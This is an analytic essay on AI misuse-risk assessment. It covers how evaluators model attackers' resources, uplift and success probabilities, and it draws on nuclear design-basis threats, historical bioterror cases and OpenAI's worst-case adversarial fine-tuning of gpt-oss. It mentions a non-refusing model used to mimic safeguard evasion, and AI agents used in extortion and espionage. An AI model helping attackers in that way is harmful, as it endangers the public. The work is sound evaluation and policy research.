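A plain product assumes that there is only one way through each stage. Anterola and colleagues argue that this is wrong for two stages of a biological attack, acquisition and delivery, because an attacker who fails by one route may succeed by another. They replace the single probability for such a stage with an OR structure:

p(stage) = 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)…(1 − rₘ)

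where each r is the chance that one route works. The terms in brackets are the chances that each route fails, so their product is the chance that they all do. If a stage has three independent routes that each work 10% of the time, the attacker passes it 27% of the time. An assessor who entered 10% would understate the attacker's chance by a factor of 2.7 for one such stage and 7.3 for two.

If both hands-on stages of the beginner's attack in the table had three routes, the success rate would rise from 0.1% to about 0.7% without AI, and from 0.5% to about 3.7% with it. The relative uplift would still be fivefold, but the absolute uplift would rise from 0.4 to 2.9 points. An assessor who overlooks alternative routes could therefore report the right relative uplift but badly underestimate the added danger.

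If AI helps with only one route, having other routes lowers the relative uplift, because they already give the attacker some chance of passing the stage. Suppose AI raises the chance of success on one of the three routes from 10% to 50%. The chance of passing the stage rises from 27% to about 60%, a relative uplift of 2.2, compared with five for an attacker who has only that route.

The OR formula assumes that the attacker has the time and money to try every route and that failure on one route doesn't make failure on the others more likely. A beginner with one weekend and $500 may get only one try. A beginner who lacks a basic skill that all three routes need will fail on all of them, so three routes are no better than one. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that experts still dispute whether there are enough substitutes at these stages, and that the answer probably varies between tiers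 of actor.

Sometimes choosing one route closes off the others. Murray and colleagues use a separate CHOICE structure for this. Their example is a thief who can smuggle data out through the network or have an insider carry it out, but can't try both without risking exposure. Having several routes helps such an attacker only by letting them pick the best one.

### Skill carries over between stages

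The chances of passing different stages are also correlated, because an attacker brings the same skill, money and equipment to all of them. Someone who has managed one difficult laboratory procedure is more likely than the average beginner to manage the next. An assessor who tests each stage on a different group of people and multiplies the average success rates will miss this correlation.

For example, suppose that one beginner in ten is talented and passes a knowledge stage and a hands-on stage 55% of the time each. The other nine pass each stage 5% of the time. The average pass rate is 10% at both stages, so multiplying the averages gives a 1% chance of passing both. The true figure is about 3.3%, because more than half the people who pass the knowledge stage are talented, and 32.5% of those who pass it also pass the hands-on stage.

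Anterola and colleagues account for the correlation between stages in their biology model by defining each stage's probability for a given tier of actor who has already passed the earlier stages. Multiplying these probabilities then gives the exact probability of passing every stage, provided that someone can estimate them. Their cyber model doesn't separate the stage probabilities by tier and ignores the correlation. Murray and colleagues suggest modeling the attacker's skill as a common cause of success at several steps.

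With either solution, assessors still need to re-estimate the later stages for attackers with AI, because AI can change who reaches them. Suppose that AI raises everyone's chance of passing the knowledge stage to 50%, whether or not they are talented. The people who pass are now a representative sample of beginners, so only 10% of them pass the hands-on stage, and 5% of all beginners pass both. The relative uplift is about 1.5. An assessor who kept the 32.5% hands-on pass rate from people without AI would predict that 16% pass both stages and report a relative uplift of five.

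### Where the constant multiplier fails

The odds model is useful for isolating the effect of the baseline, but there is no strong reason to think that an AI system multiplies everyone's odds by the same number. Even when the AI multiplied the odds by nine at all three stages, the beginner's odds of completing the attack rose by a factor of about 143 and the funded team's by about 11. An assessor who applied the 4.7-fold odds from the protocol-writing study of non-experts to specialists, or to a complete attack, would be assuming something the study didn't test.

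Using AI well may take skill. CSIS observes that model performance varies substantially with the user's expertise, as well as with prompts, tools and time. A specialist can ask a precise question and notice a wrong answer, while a beginner may follow a mistake for weeks. If AI only doubled the beginner's chance of success in the first table, from 0.1% to 0.2%, the beginner's relative uplift would be smaller than the trained group's threefold gain. The specialist team's success rate on that task still couldn't rise by more than five percentage points, so its skill with AI would give it an advantage only on harder tasks.

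AI may also replace skill altogether. Suppose an AI agent can carry out a whole attack and succeeds 60% of the time, no matter who uses it. The beginner's chance of success rises from 0.1% to 60% and the trained group's from 25% to 60%, while the specialists ignore the agent and stay at 95%. Both relative and absolute uplift are greatest for the beginner, and 1,000 beginners would add about 600 successful attacks a year. Cyber attacks are probably closer to this case than biological ones because, as CSIS points out, entire cyber operations take place online. Anterola and colleagues add that the number of attacks by fully autonomous systems may depend on what the AI can do rather than on how many people want to attack. If so, the most important resource in the actor profile may be the money to run the system.

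In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) estimates that the multiplier varies with people's training. He considers a hypothetical AI that coaches people through laboratory work and attack planning, and estimates what share of each of three groups could make a virus in a laboratory. The last three columns are calculated from his figures.

| Group | Size | Without AI | With AI | Relative uplift | Absolute uplift | Odds multiplier |
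|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology PhDs with laboratory training | 150,000 | 20% | 40% | 2 | 20 points | 2.7 |
| Graduates in science, technology, engineering or mathematics | 20 million | 1% | 11% | 11 | 10 points | 12 |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1% | 1% | 10 | 0.9 points | 10 |

The PhDs gain the most percentage points, but the AI adds only 30,000 capable people among them, compared with about two million graduates and 1.8 million others. Nearly all of these people would never attempt an attack, so the numbers measure ability rather than danger. The multiplier is lower for PhDs, as one would expect if the AI partly replaced training they already had. But these figures are Righetti's judgements about a system he defined in advance as enabling an additional 10% of graduates, so they can't show whether a real AI system would help graduates more than PhDs.

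## The case for assuming a well-resourced attacker

Nobody can predict very well how much an AI system would help each kind of attacker. An assessor can partly avoid having to predict this by giving the system to a team about as capable as the strongest attacker worth worrying about. If that team can't carry out an attack even with the AI's help, the assessor may not need to work out how much the AI would help weaker attackers.

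### Ruling out weaker attackers

This rule-out argument, also called an inability argument, assumes that more resources never lower an attacker's chance of success with the AI. Under that assumption, if the strong team succeeds at most 1% of the time, so does everyone with fewer resources.

The premise holds only if the stronger attacker has at least as much of everything that matters. Attackers who differ only in money meet this condition, because the richer one can leave the extra unspent and do whatever the poorer one would have done. But in the earlier three-stage example, the funded team had more knowledge than the skilled technician and was worse at the hands-on stages, passing each 70% of the time against the technician's 90%. If an AI guaranteed success at the knowledge stage, the team would complete the attack 49% of the time and the technician 81%. An assessor who tested only the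 team would have underestimated the technician, and the obvious remedy is to put some technicians on the team.

The premise can also fail because of how people behave in tests. Experienced scientists might ignore the AI and work as they always have, while a student follows its instructions closely. The scientists could have followed them too, so the premise still holds for the best result they could have achieved, but testers only see what they did.

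The inference doesn't run in reverse. A strong-team test can clear a model, but if the team succeeds, a beginner may still fail.

Even a negative result is rarely as conclusive as it sounds. If 20 specialist teams all fail, the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate is still about 14%, and few assessors could recruit that many teams. The limit is also per attempt, and at a success rate of 1%, a thousand beginners making one attempt each would produce about ten successful attacks. A negative result is most convincing when the strong team fails badly, for example by never getting past the second of six stages.

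### Why an average attacker is too weak

Attackers can choose their method after finding out what the AI is good at. Suppose three methods work 1%, 4% and 40% of the time with its help. The average is 15%, but an attacker who knows these figures will choose the third and succeed 40% of the time. Attackers can also choose their targets. Golden Gate Institute's *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium*, a briefing drawing on a panel's comments, points out that the fastest attackers can go after the slowest defenders.

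An attacker's resources can also grow. Someone who lacks a skill can recruit a person who has it, buy the service or wait until it becomes cheaper, so the typical person at the start of a plot may be much weaker than the group that eventually attacks. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *National nuclear security threat assessment, design basis threats and representative threat statements* (2021) advises governments to consider adversaries who plan attacks in several stages over long periods, as well as credible capabilities that no adversary has yet demonstrated. However, every extra recruit or purchase is another chance to get caught, so it would be wrong to assume that every amateur can turn into a funded team.

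The case for assuming a well-resourced attacker is strongest when a company publishes a model's weights. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model, but no company can recall weights that people have already downloaded. The assessment therefore has to cover anyone who might misuse the model while it remains useful, including people who haven't yet considered an attack.

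Over time, other people will probably find ways to get more out of the same weights. They may write better software to run the model or find cheaper ways to retrain it. A test shows only what the testers could get out of the model with the tools they had. Work that takes an expert team months today might be available as a free download in two years, so assuming a well-resourced attacker now can help estimate what an ordinary attacker could do later.

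Assuming a strong attacker in this way adds a safety margin. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, recommend thresholds with adequate margins and want developers to err on the side of safety when data are scarce. But nobody knows how much future progress a given attacker budget represents. An extra $1 million might be equivalent to six months of improvement in tools or to five years.

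### The design basis threat in nuclear security

Nuclear regulators have long required sites to defend against a specified attacker. A government body writes a description of this attacker, called a *design basis threat*, and the site's operator plans defences that can withstand it. The operator must meet this standard even if it thinks real terrorists are probably weaker.

The current US regulation, *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope* in the eCFR, describes well-trained attackers who are willing to kill or die, may attack in several groups and have help from a knowledgeable insider. Operators must also prepare for vehicle bombs and cyber attacks. In the 1990s, operators had to plan for a much weaker adversary. According to Nuclear Engineering International, it consisted of three attackers and an insider who supplied information but took no part in the assault.

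The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the American nuclear regulator, keeps the exact number of attackers in its design basis threat secret. When it revised the threat after the attacks of September 11, 2001, some members of the public wanted the number to be comparable to the 19 hijackers. The NRC disagreed in *Design Basis Threat* (2007), the final version of the revised rule. It noted that one government report had counted four separate hijackings, although the FBI had counted a single act by four coordinated teams. Officials could disagree about how many people an attacker had even when the attack had already happened.

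The IAEA sets out how a government should choose the adversary:

- It starts with every adversary that its intelligence suggests is credible, and drops those without the capability to cause unacceptable harm. It can't drop one because the site's existing guards would stop it.
- It can then drop adversaries who have neither the motivation nor the intention to attack, but should be careful about dropping a highly capable group for this reason alone. It records its reasons each time.
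- It combines the remaining adversaries into types. Each type must be a combination of attributes that could realistically occur together, not a collection of the most extreme attributes of different groups.
- It adjusts the result for policy. A wish to be conservative usually raises the assumed capabilities, while weighing costs against benefits may lower them.

The third step limits one way cautious assumptions can accumulate, a problem that gets worse when assessors multiply several of them. The IAEA also suggests reviewing the threat periodically, for example every 12 to 18 months. That would probably be too slow for AI, because the tools available to attackers can change substantially within a year.

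A design basis threat is deliberately weaker than the worst imaginable attacker. Above some level of attacker capability, the IAEA makes the state, rather than the operator, primarily responsible for the defence. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes its version as the largest adversary against which private security forces can reasonably be expected to defend. The limit therefore depends on what the guards can do, including which weapons they can legally carry, as well as on what terrorists can do.

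The NRC insists that it didn't base the level of threat it assumes on cost. But in 2006 the GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the way the NRC had gathered feedback made it look as if the agency had changed the assumed threat to suit what the industry thought it could feasibly defend against. NRC officials replied that they had based the changes on further analysis of intelligence.

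AI companies, by contrast, choose the attackers in their own thresholds. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) argues that the United States set safety thresholds for nuclear power and other critical systems differently, largely through broad deliberation among elected representatives, regulators and experts. GAO's finding suggests that the nuclear process wasn't always so independent of industry. Still, an AI company can switch to a weaker attacker by rewording its threshold after testing a model, an option nuclear operators don't have after seeing how their guards perform.

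The nuclear precedent supports assuming a strong attacker when assessing feasibility. It helps much less with assessing uplift, because a design basis threat has no baseline for measuring added capability. Guards have to stop the attackers whether or not a new tool made them stronger. An AI company also doesn't guard the targets of an attack, so there is no obvious point at which its responsibility ends and the state's begins.

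### OpenAI's worst-case study

OpenAI assumed a strong attacker when deciding whether to publish the weights of gpt-oss-120b, a language model it released in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes an adversary with machine-learning expertise, good infrastructure, the ability to collect specialised data and a computing budget of, for example, seven figures in US dollars. That budget would use up everything RAND allows an OC3 group for an operation, but an OC4 group could afford it. To play the adversary, the researchers modified the model to make it as capable as they could in biology and hacking, then tested it.

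OpenAI assumed that the adversary couldn't train a comparable model from scratch. This is a sensible upper limit for measuring what a release adds, because a group that can build its own equivalent gains relatively little from OpenAI's model. OpenAI's "worst case" therefore left out the strongest actors, as a design basis threat does.

OpenAI's researchers compared the modified gpt-oss with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with o3, OpenAI's closed model. For biology they used a version of o3 that didn't refuse requests, to approximate what an attacker could get by evading its safeguards. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its High threshold. If a strong adversary couldn't make gpt-oss more capable than o3, OpenAI could argue that gpt-oss was below the threshold too.

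In biology, the modified model beat o3 by one point on one of the four main tests and did worse on the other three. On further tests from SecureBio, a non-profit, it performed about as well as o3 on average and roughly three to five points better than DeepSeek's model with web browsing. It was generally the most capable of the open-weight models in biology, but it still did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

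In hacking, no version of gpt-oss beat o3. In simulated networks, no model completed any task without hints. On a set of professional-level hacking puzzles, the researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of them. They thought a well-resourced group might be able to make that many attempts offline, but that needing so many would probably deter an attacker trying to stay unnoticed on a live system. The number of attempts an attacker can make therefore depends on the risk of detection as well as on money.

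Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability without substantially advancing the frontier. Their findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights. They had not modified the rival open models in the same way, so they probably erred on the side of caution by underestimating those models and overestimating how much gpt-oss added.

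The study could also have underestimated what a real adversary would get out of the model, since the researchers acknowledge that they had limited data and used fairly simple tools. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the lead author described the aim as a rough "upper bound" on possible harm, so it is not a strict limit. The study also measured the model's test scores rather than what people could do with its help. OpenAI's High threshold in biology concerns novices, but no novices took part.

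The assumed adversary was strong in machine learning, which is a different resource from skill in biology. This assumption still makes sense if a well-funded group modifies the model and passes it on to novices. The researchers note that preparing some of their data took more expertise than a novice would probably have, which makes their result a more cautious estimate of what novices could do alone.

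### What outside reviewers found

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the study's methods before the release. METR (2025) reports making 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI counted nine as adopted. One was to clarify how much computing power, expertise and data the study assumed "low-resource actors" would have. The published paper specifies the adversary with the seven-figure budget, who would not be low-resource by most standards. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish, but reports that this didn't change its conclusions.

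METR's main remaining concern was the threshold for High. The case for releasing gpt-oss depended heavily on o3 being below High, yet o3 had exceeded the expert baseline on three of OpenAI's four biology tests. The exception was ProtocolQA, which tests finding errors in laboratory protocols. o3 also fell below the expert level on TroubleshootingBench, a newer test. METR asked for clear criteria for High. OpenAI replied that it makes a holistic judgement, and later that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds", but it didn't share them. So outsiders didn't know what score would have stopped the release, though they could see how strong the assumed attacker was.

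The review also left out some better-resourced actors. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that does major retraining for its own purposes and then publishes the new weights. A malicious user with very little money could benefit from this work, even if the start-up intends no harm. The omission is serious in a worst-case assessment of a release that nobody can undo, because the attacker's own budget no longer limits how capable the model can become.

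Wallace and colleagues emphasized the comparison with existing models more than OpenAI had for earlier releases, because OpenAI can do so little after releasing weights. This is slightly surprising, since irreversibility seems at least as good a reason to worry about absolute risk. They do warn that developers should consider absolute risk too, to catch a gradual increase over many releases.

### When the strong attacker doesn't need the AI

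The main objection to assuming a well-resourced attacker is that such an attacker may already succeed without AI, which leaves little room for uplift (the ceiling effect). A member of the Golden Gate Institute's panel said that state attackers already carry out successful attacks on infrastructure at little cost without AI, and that they are usually limited by what they know about the target, not by technical ability. The same briefing lists giving sophisticated abilities to attackers with few resources among the most consequential things AI could do, partly because those attackers may worry less about retaliation.

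Defenders of the strong-attacker assumption can reply that feasibility and uplift need separate tests. Testing with a strong team shows whether anyone in scope can carry out the attack with the AI. If so, the assessor measures uplift by comparing people with and without the AI, using groups whose baseline leaves room for improvement. That way, the assessor doesn't take a small gain among specialists as evidence that the AI would give everyone else little help.

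Sometimes the first test is enough. An attacker's absolute uplift can't exceed their success rate with the AI, so if the strong team succeeds at most 1% of the time and the rule-out premise holds, no weaker attacker gains more than one percentage point. Relative uplift isn't limited in this way, because a beginner's success rate without the AI can be close to zero.

This reply means, however, that an assessment can rely on a well-resourced attacker alone only if the strong team fails. For attacks that strong groups can already carry out without AI, the feasibility test will come out positive whatever the model can do. The rule-out argument is therefore most useful for things that even specialists can't yet do, such as making some novel weapons. As AI improves and strong teams start to succeed, companies will be able to clear fewer models this way. A company whose threshold concerns novices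 will then need evidence about what novices can do with the model.

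## The case for assuming a modestly resourced attacker

Specialists can show a company whether an attack is possible with its model's help, but few of the people who might misuse the model are specialists. An assessor who makes the typical-actor assumption starts with the people most likely to try an attack. The argument is that people with modest skill and money vastly outnumber experts, have less to lose than a government, and could gain more from AI than anyone else.

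### Numbers and restraint

Suppose one person in ten million (an invented rate) wants to carry out an attack, regardless of education. Based on Righetti's estimates of how many people have each level of training, 20 would-be attackers would have no technical degree, two would be graduates, and probably none would have a biology PhD.

States also have reasons to hold back. A member of the Golden Gate Institute's panel described a "glass house" effect in cyber attacks, where no country wants to attack first because every country is vulnerable. A state that exploits a secret software flaw may also lose the use of it, because the victim can find and fix it. States may therefore leave much of their capability unused, and a better AI model wouldn't necessarily lead them to attack more often. Smaller attackers can fear consequences too. One ransomware gang apologised after an affiliate attacked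 a children's hospital. But someone who expects to die in the attack, or never to be identified, has little reason to hold back.

Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories who studied the history of biological weapons found that groups and individuals had generally been more willing than states to use pathogens and toxins, although both had struggled with the technical steps. If lack of skill is the main obstacle for people who are already willing, an AI that supplied the skill could lead to attacks that wouldn't otherwise happen.

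CSIS considers a capability significantly dangerous if, among other things, it lets more people cause harm. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, similarly advise AI developers to avoid enabling "new would-be attackers" while continuing to develop advanced cyber capabilities.

### Who has tried

For *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes*, Carus (1998) searched public sources for twentieth-century cases in which someone used, acquired, threatened to use or took an interest in a biological agent. The February 2001 revision, published before that year's anthrax letters, contains 180 confirmed cases that didn't involve a state.

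| Furthest point reached | Terrorists | Criminals | Motive unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat or hoax | 13 | 29 | 95 |
| Interest in an agent | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Acquired an agent | 3 | 7 | 2 |
| Used an agent or tried to | 5 | 16 | 0 |
| Total | 27 | 56 | 97 |

Carus could confirm only one terrorist attack that made anybody ill. In 1984 the Rajneeshees, a religious cult with a commune in Oregon, contaminated restaurant salad bars with salmonella. An estimated 751 people fell ill and nobody died. A nurse set up the project and relied on a trained laboratory technician to grow the bacteria. The cult had considered a more dangerous pathogen but rejected it, mainly because an outbreak would have attracted too much attention. Only four of the 27 terrorist cases involved a plan for mass murder, so even people willing to use a biological agent often show some restraint.

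Carus found that lone perpetrators acquired an agent in 19 of 43 cases, which suggests that a large organisation wasn't essential. Carus also found that people with no known scientific or medical training did so in only five or six of 36 cases. Training seems to have mattered more than staff, although these categories overlap and Carus lacked the relevant information for most of the 180 cases.

A larger and more recent database comes from START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland. It succeeds POICN, which *Pick Your POICN* (Binder and Ackerman, 2019) introduced with 517 events. *Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025) counts 593 ideologically motivated plots and attacks between 1990 and 2024 that involved chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Of these, 284 were attacks or attempted attacks, and only 28 of those used a biological agent. The 284 together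 killed at least 546 people, or about 16 a year, though the true number is probably higher.

Binder concludes that the attackers generally lacked significant chemical or biological skills, which supports assuming modest skill, but they were not necessarily working alone or without money. Formal groups accounted for 64% of the events and individuals for only 14%. At least 43% of the attacks took place during an active insurgency, and Binder notes that insurgents often have more resources and a more stable base than terrorists. But in a separate set of 71 criminal cases, individuals were responsible for 87%. An assessor modeling the typical attacker therefore has to decide whether to count terrorists or criminals.

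Attackers with little training can do serious harm. Binder found 12 individual criminals who each killed at least five people and together killed 203, and only one of them was known to have an advanced education. Most of the attackers in Binder's data used or sought chemicals, so these killings are probably better evidence about chemical attacks than about biological ones.

Overall, though, educated people are surprisingly common in the records. Binder could establish the education of only 148 of 541 individual attackers and plotters, but of those 148, 105 had at least some university education, most often in a medical field. News reports may mention a degree more often than the lack of one. People with relevant training may also be more inclined to plan such attacks, in which case calculations like the one above exaggerate the danger from everyone else.

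A more worrying possibility is that untrained people are just as willing but give up early or choose another weapon, so few of them appear in the data. There is some evidence of this in the 32 abandoned plots Binder knows of, 12 of which led to a plot with conventional weapons. Other people who carried out bombings or shootings may have considered a chemical or biological attack first, although nobody has shown how many. AI could have a large effect on such people, because they already intend to kill and need only a reason to think the less familiar weapon would work.

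### Aum Shinrikyo: money or skill?

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had far more money than most of the attackers in these records, but its biological attacks still failed. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* reports that by 1995 the cult had about 10,000 members and two dozen properties in Japan, and had spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological programme had studied veterinary medicine and gone on to doctoral studies in virology. Between 1990 and 1993 the cult released large amounts of material that it hoped would cause disease or poisoning, but it apparently harmed nobody, and even members who accidentally exposed themselves stayed well.

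Money can't have been the main limit, because the same cult succeeded with chemical weapons. It made the nerve agent sarin and killed people with it several times, most famously on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Both programmes had the same leader, drew on the same funds and had to stay secret. Researchers interviewed senior members of the cult for *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011). Richard Danzig, who led the study, thought the difference lay in the kind of skill required. He said that a trained chemist can follow a recipe, but growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel" (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). Bleek makes a similar point about the head of the biological programme, whose training in virology hadn't given him tacit knowledge of working with bacteria.

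The cult also had problems besides a lack of skill. It tested one of its products on mice, saw no effect and released it anyway. It avoided legitimate suppliers because it feared the police could trace a purchase, and a bigger budget wouldn't have removed that obstacle. Its leader changed direction on a whim. Bleek thinks the programme had so many weaknesses that if the cult had fixed any one of them, the programme would probably still have failed at another stage, but he warns that a future group might be less inept.

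Aum is a single, very strange case, but it shows why "modestly resourced" is a poor description of an attacker. The cult's budget would rank it at least with RAND's OC3 groups, but its skill in practical bacteriology was much closer to a beginner's. An assessor who sorted attackers by money would test a strong team of scientists to represent Aum and learn little about how much AI would have helped the cult. The historical record is a better argument for assuming modest skill than for assuming a small budget.

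### The marginal-risk argument

Another, more theoretical argument for assuming a modestly resourced attacker is based on *marginal risk*, the risk that a model adds to what already exists. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) develops the idea for general-purpose AI models whose weights are widely available. It defines their marginal risk as the increase in risk from intentional misuse beyond that from closed models or from older technologies such as web search.

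*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises the six steps of Kapoor and colleagues' framework. The assessor first specifies the threat, estimates the risk that exists without open models, and examines existing defences. The assessor then provides evidence of the marginal risk, which is the risk the model adds, works out how hard it would be to defend against, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues surveyed research on seven kinds of misuse and found that, in most cases, past studies hadn't clearly assessed the marginal risk.

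Marginal risk is the expected harm with the model minus the expected harm without it. The two may be almost equal for a state that can already carry out the attack but holds back for political reasons. For people who used to fail or never tried, the expected harm without the model is close to zero, so nearly all the harm they do with it counts as marginal risk.

This is a good reason not to judge a model only by how it helps attackers who already succeed, but a weaker reason to test beginners in particular. In the earlier example of equal help, the trained group, which succeeded 25% of the time without AI, gained far more percentage points than the beginners. And if nobody can make a weapon yet, experts can't cause harm with it without the model either, and they are the most likely to succeed with the model's help.

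The choice of attacker also affects what counts as an existing alternative to the model. A model that repeats dangerous information already online may add no risk if the attacker is an expert, but it may help a beginner who can't find the right page, understand it or notice that it is wrong. Assessors who assume a modestly resourced attacker therefore have to measure what beginners achieve with web search, not just check whether the information is available.

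The U.S. AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST, the American government's standards agency, adopted the marginal-risk approach in its draft guidelines for AI developers, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025). The second draft, from January 2025, appears to be the latest version. NIST closed its consultation that March, and Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* lists no final text.

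The draft guidelines advise developers to compare a model with the tools attackers already have, and to consider how many malicious actors there may be, how willing they are to cause harm and what capacity they have. Number and willingness favour the modest profile, but capacity may count against it. The 2023 executive order behind the guidelines was more specific about biological and chemical weapons, covering models that substantially lower the barrier for "non-experts".

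To test safeguards, however, the institute wants a red team (testers who play the attacker) that is "adequately resourced". If the testers have less expertise or time than the relevant attacker, the developer should compensate, for example by giving them more access to the model or splitting a complex task into parts. A developer could follow this advice while assuming a modest attacker, but would have to make sure its testers were no weaker than that attacker.

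### When most attacks fail

A large relative uplift for beginners may still add very little harm. Suppose that AI raises a beginner's chance of completing a biological attack from 0.1% to 1%, a tenfold increase (both figures are invented). Binder counts 28 biological attacks in 35 years, or 0.8 a year. Even if beginners had carried out all of them, AI would add only about 0.007 successes a year, or one every 140 years. To add one success per decade, beginners would have to make about 11 attempts a year, 14 times the recorded rate. The argument from numbers is therefore much weaker if it counts only the people who attempt attacks, rather than everyone who could attempt one.

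One extra success every 140 years would still be alarming if it killed a million people, an average of about 7,000 deaths a year, but it would hardly matter if it resembled the Oregon poisonings. So the case for worrying about beginners depends partly on whether AI would help them do much more damage, which a trial that measures only success rates can't show.

The number of attempts could also change. Carus warned that future attackers might behave differently from past ones, as the trend since then illustrates. In Carus's data, 19 of the 27 terrorist cases occurred in the 1990s, which suggested rapidly growing interest. In Binder's data, ideologically motivated events have generally declined since about 2000, and every biological attack or attempt since 2011 has used a toxin rather than a living pathogen. A forecast based on the 1990s would therefore have predicted far too many plots, and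 one based on the later decline could be just as wrong if AI makes people think they can succeed.

Aguirre and colleagues found limited evidence of one way this could happen. In their hacking trial, novices seemed to benefit most from AI at the start of an attack, and the researchers suggest that it gave them some mix of basic skills and motivation to continue. People who would once have given up after a day might persist for months. Past plotters who gave up and paid volunteers who know the exercise will end are both poor guides to how those people would perform.

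A test on beginners also provides little evidence about experts. For example, the wet-lab trial in which AI made no significant difference to novices doesn't show how much the same models would help a trained microbiologist. A group like Aum, with laboratories, millions of dollars and a virologist, might need help with only a few steps its own people couldn't do, and a trial with beginners could easily miss how much that help mattered.

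## The case for modelling the whole range of attackers

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes two AI-assisted cyber attacks that Anthropic reported in 2025, from opposite ends of the range of attackers. A criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to steal data from 17 organisations in a month and demand ransoms. Later that year, a Chinese state-sponsored group had AI carry out 80–90% of the tactical work in an espionage campaign. An assessor who had prepared only for amateurs or only for states would have missed one of them. Neither attacker fits Amazon's cyber threshold, which specifies a "moderately skilled actor", such as someone with an undergraduate's understanding of hacking.

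Some researchers think assessors shouldn't choose a single attacker at all. Assessors would instead estimate the harm from each actor tier, with and without the AI, and add up the differences:

added expected harm = sum over tiers of (N₁ × P₁ × h₁ − N₀ × P₀ × h₀)

As before, N is the number of attempts per year, P is the chance of success, and h is the damage per success. Subscript 1 marks the values with the AI, and subscript 0 the values without it.

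Suppose one tier of attackers makes 100 attempts a year without AI, succeeds 10% of the time and does $1 million of damage per success, or $10 million a year. With AI, it makes 150 attempts and succeeds 20% of the time, doing $30 million of damage. The higher success rate alone would have added $10 million and the extra attempts alone $5 million. The remaining $5 million arises because the extra attempts also succeed more often. Anterola and colleagues count the extra attempts in their cyber model at the AI-assisted success rate, but leave out any improvement in the attempts people would have made anyway. In this example, they would count only $10 million of the $20 million increase.

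The sum is useful mainly because it requires assessors to state an estimate for every tier of attacker. An assessor who bases a release decision only on a trial with beginners in effect treats the risk from every other tier as zero.

### SaferAI's six steps

Murray and colleagues set out a method for producing such estimates. Most of them work at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies how to manage AI risks.

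1. Choose scenarios. Each scenario combines an actor, a target and a method of attack. Standard lists for cyber attacks give 560 combinations. The modellers drop implausible ones, such as an amateur attacking a well-guarded defence site, and keep a sample that reflects past attacks and the main ways AI could help.
2. Build a model of each scenario. It has four factors: the number of actors, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of passing every step of the attack, and the damage per success. The first two are separate because AI could attract new attackers or let existing ones work faster.
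3. Set the baseline. The modellers estimate each factor without AI, using historical rates, incident reports and case studies.
4. Choose indicators, which are measurements of an AI system that serve as evidence about the factors. SaferAI mostly uses benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), because uplift trials cost a lot and go out of date with each new model.
5. Elicit uplift. The modellers ask experts to suppose that a particular benchmark task is the hardest an AI can reliably solve, and to estimate each factor for attackers who have that AI. The experts answer alone, discuss their answers and then answer again. They repeat this for about five levels of difficulty.
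6. Propagate uncertainty. Experts give a range for each factor as well as a best guess. A computer draws a value for every factor from these ranges, calculates the harm, and repeats this many times (a *Monte Carlo simulation*). The result is a spread of possible harms, from which the modellers can read off, for example, the chance that annual damage exceeds $1 billion.

Each run of the simulation takes all its values from one expert. An expert who is optimistic about one step is probably optimistic about the others, so mixing experts within a run would let their optimism and pessimism cancel out and make the final range too narrow.

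SaferAI tested its baseline review by secretly changing three of 12 probabilities, along with the reasons given for them, before sending all 12 to a cybersecurity expert. The expert objected to all three. This is mildly encouraging, but the test involved only one person, and an expert who spots planted errors may still make the same mistakes as the modellers.

Eliciting estimates from experts is the weakest part of the method, since nobody has observed how solving a given benchmark task translates into successful crimes. It is also slow, so SaferAI has experimented with having a language model play five experts. The simulated experts' estimates closely followed those of one of two human groups, but that doesn't show which group was right.

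SaferAI doesn't claim to calculate the total risk from an AI system. Its modellers gave up some breadth because experts could give credible estimates only for quite detailed scenarios. Summing the risk over all tiers is therefore an ideal, and a real model will leave out some attackers and some methods of attack.

### From a harm limit to a capability level

An estimate of harm is useful for a release decision only if someone has decided how much harm is too much. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) call this limit a *risk threshold*, which specifies an acceptable likelihood and severity of harm. Under US aviation rules, for example, failures that would prevent a safe landing may occur at most once in a billion flight hours.

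Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies set a risk threshold, model how AI could lead to harm, and use this to find the capability level at which the risk would exceed the threshold without further safeguards. That level can become the capability threshold. The company then bases its release decisions mainly on capability tests, since capabilities are easier to measure than risk. They advise against relying for now on direct estimates of each new AI model's risk, because such estimates are too unreliable and a company that wants to release a model has an incentive to produce a low one.

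Even here, they want risk estimates to inform the capability threshold alongside expert judgement and safe design principles, not to determine it. A company could also use a risk threshold directly without treating it as an automatic veto. Exceeding it might oblige the company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run more tests.

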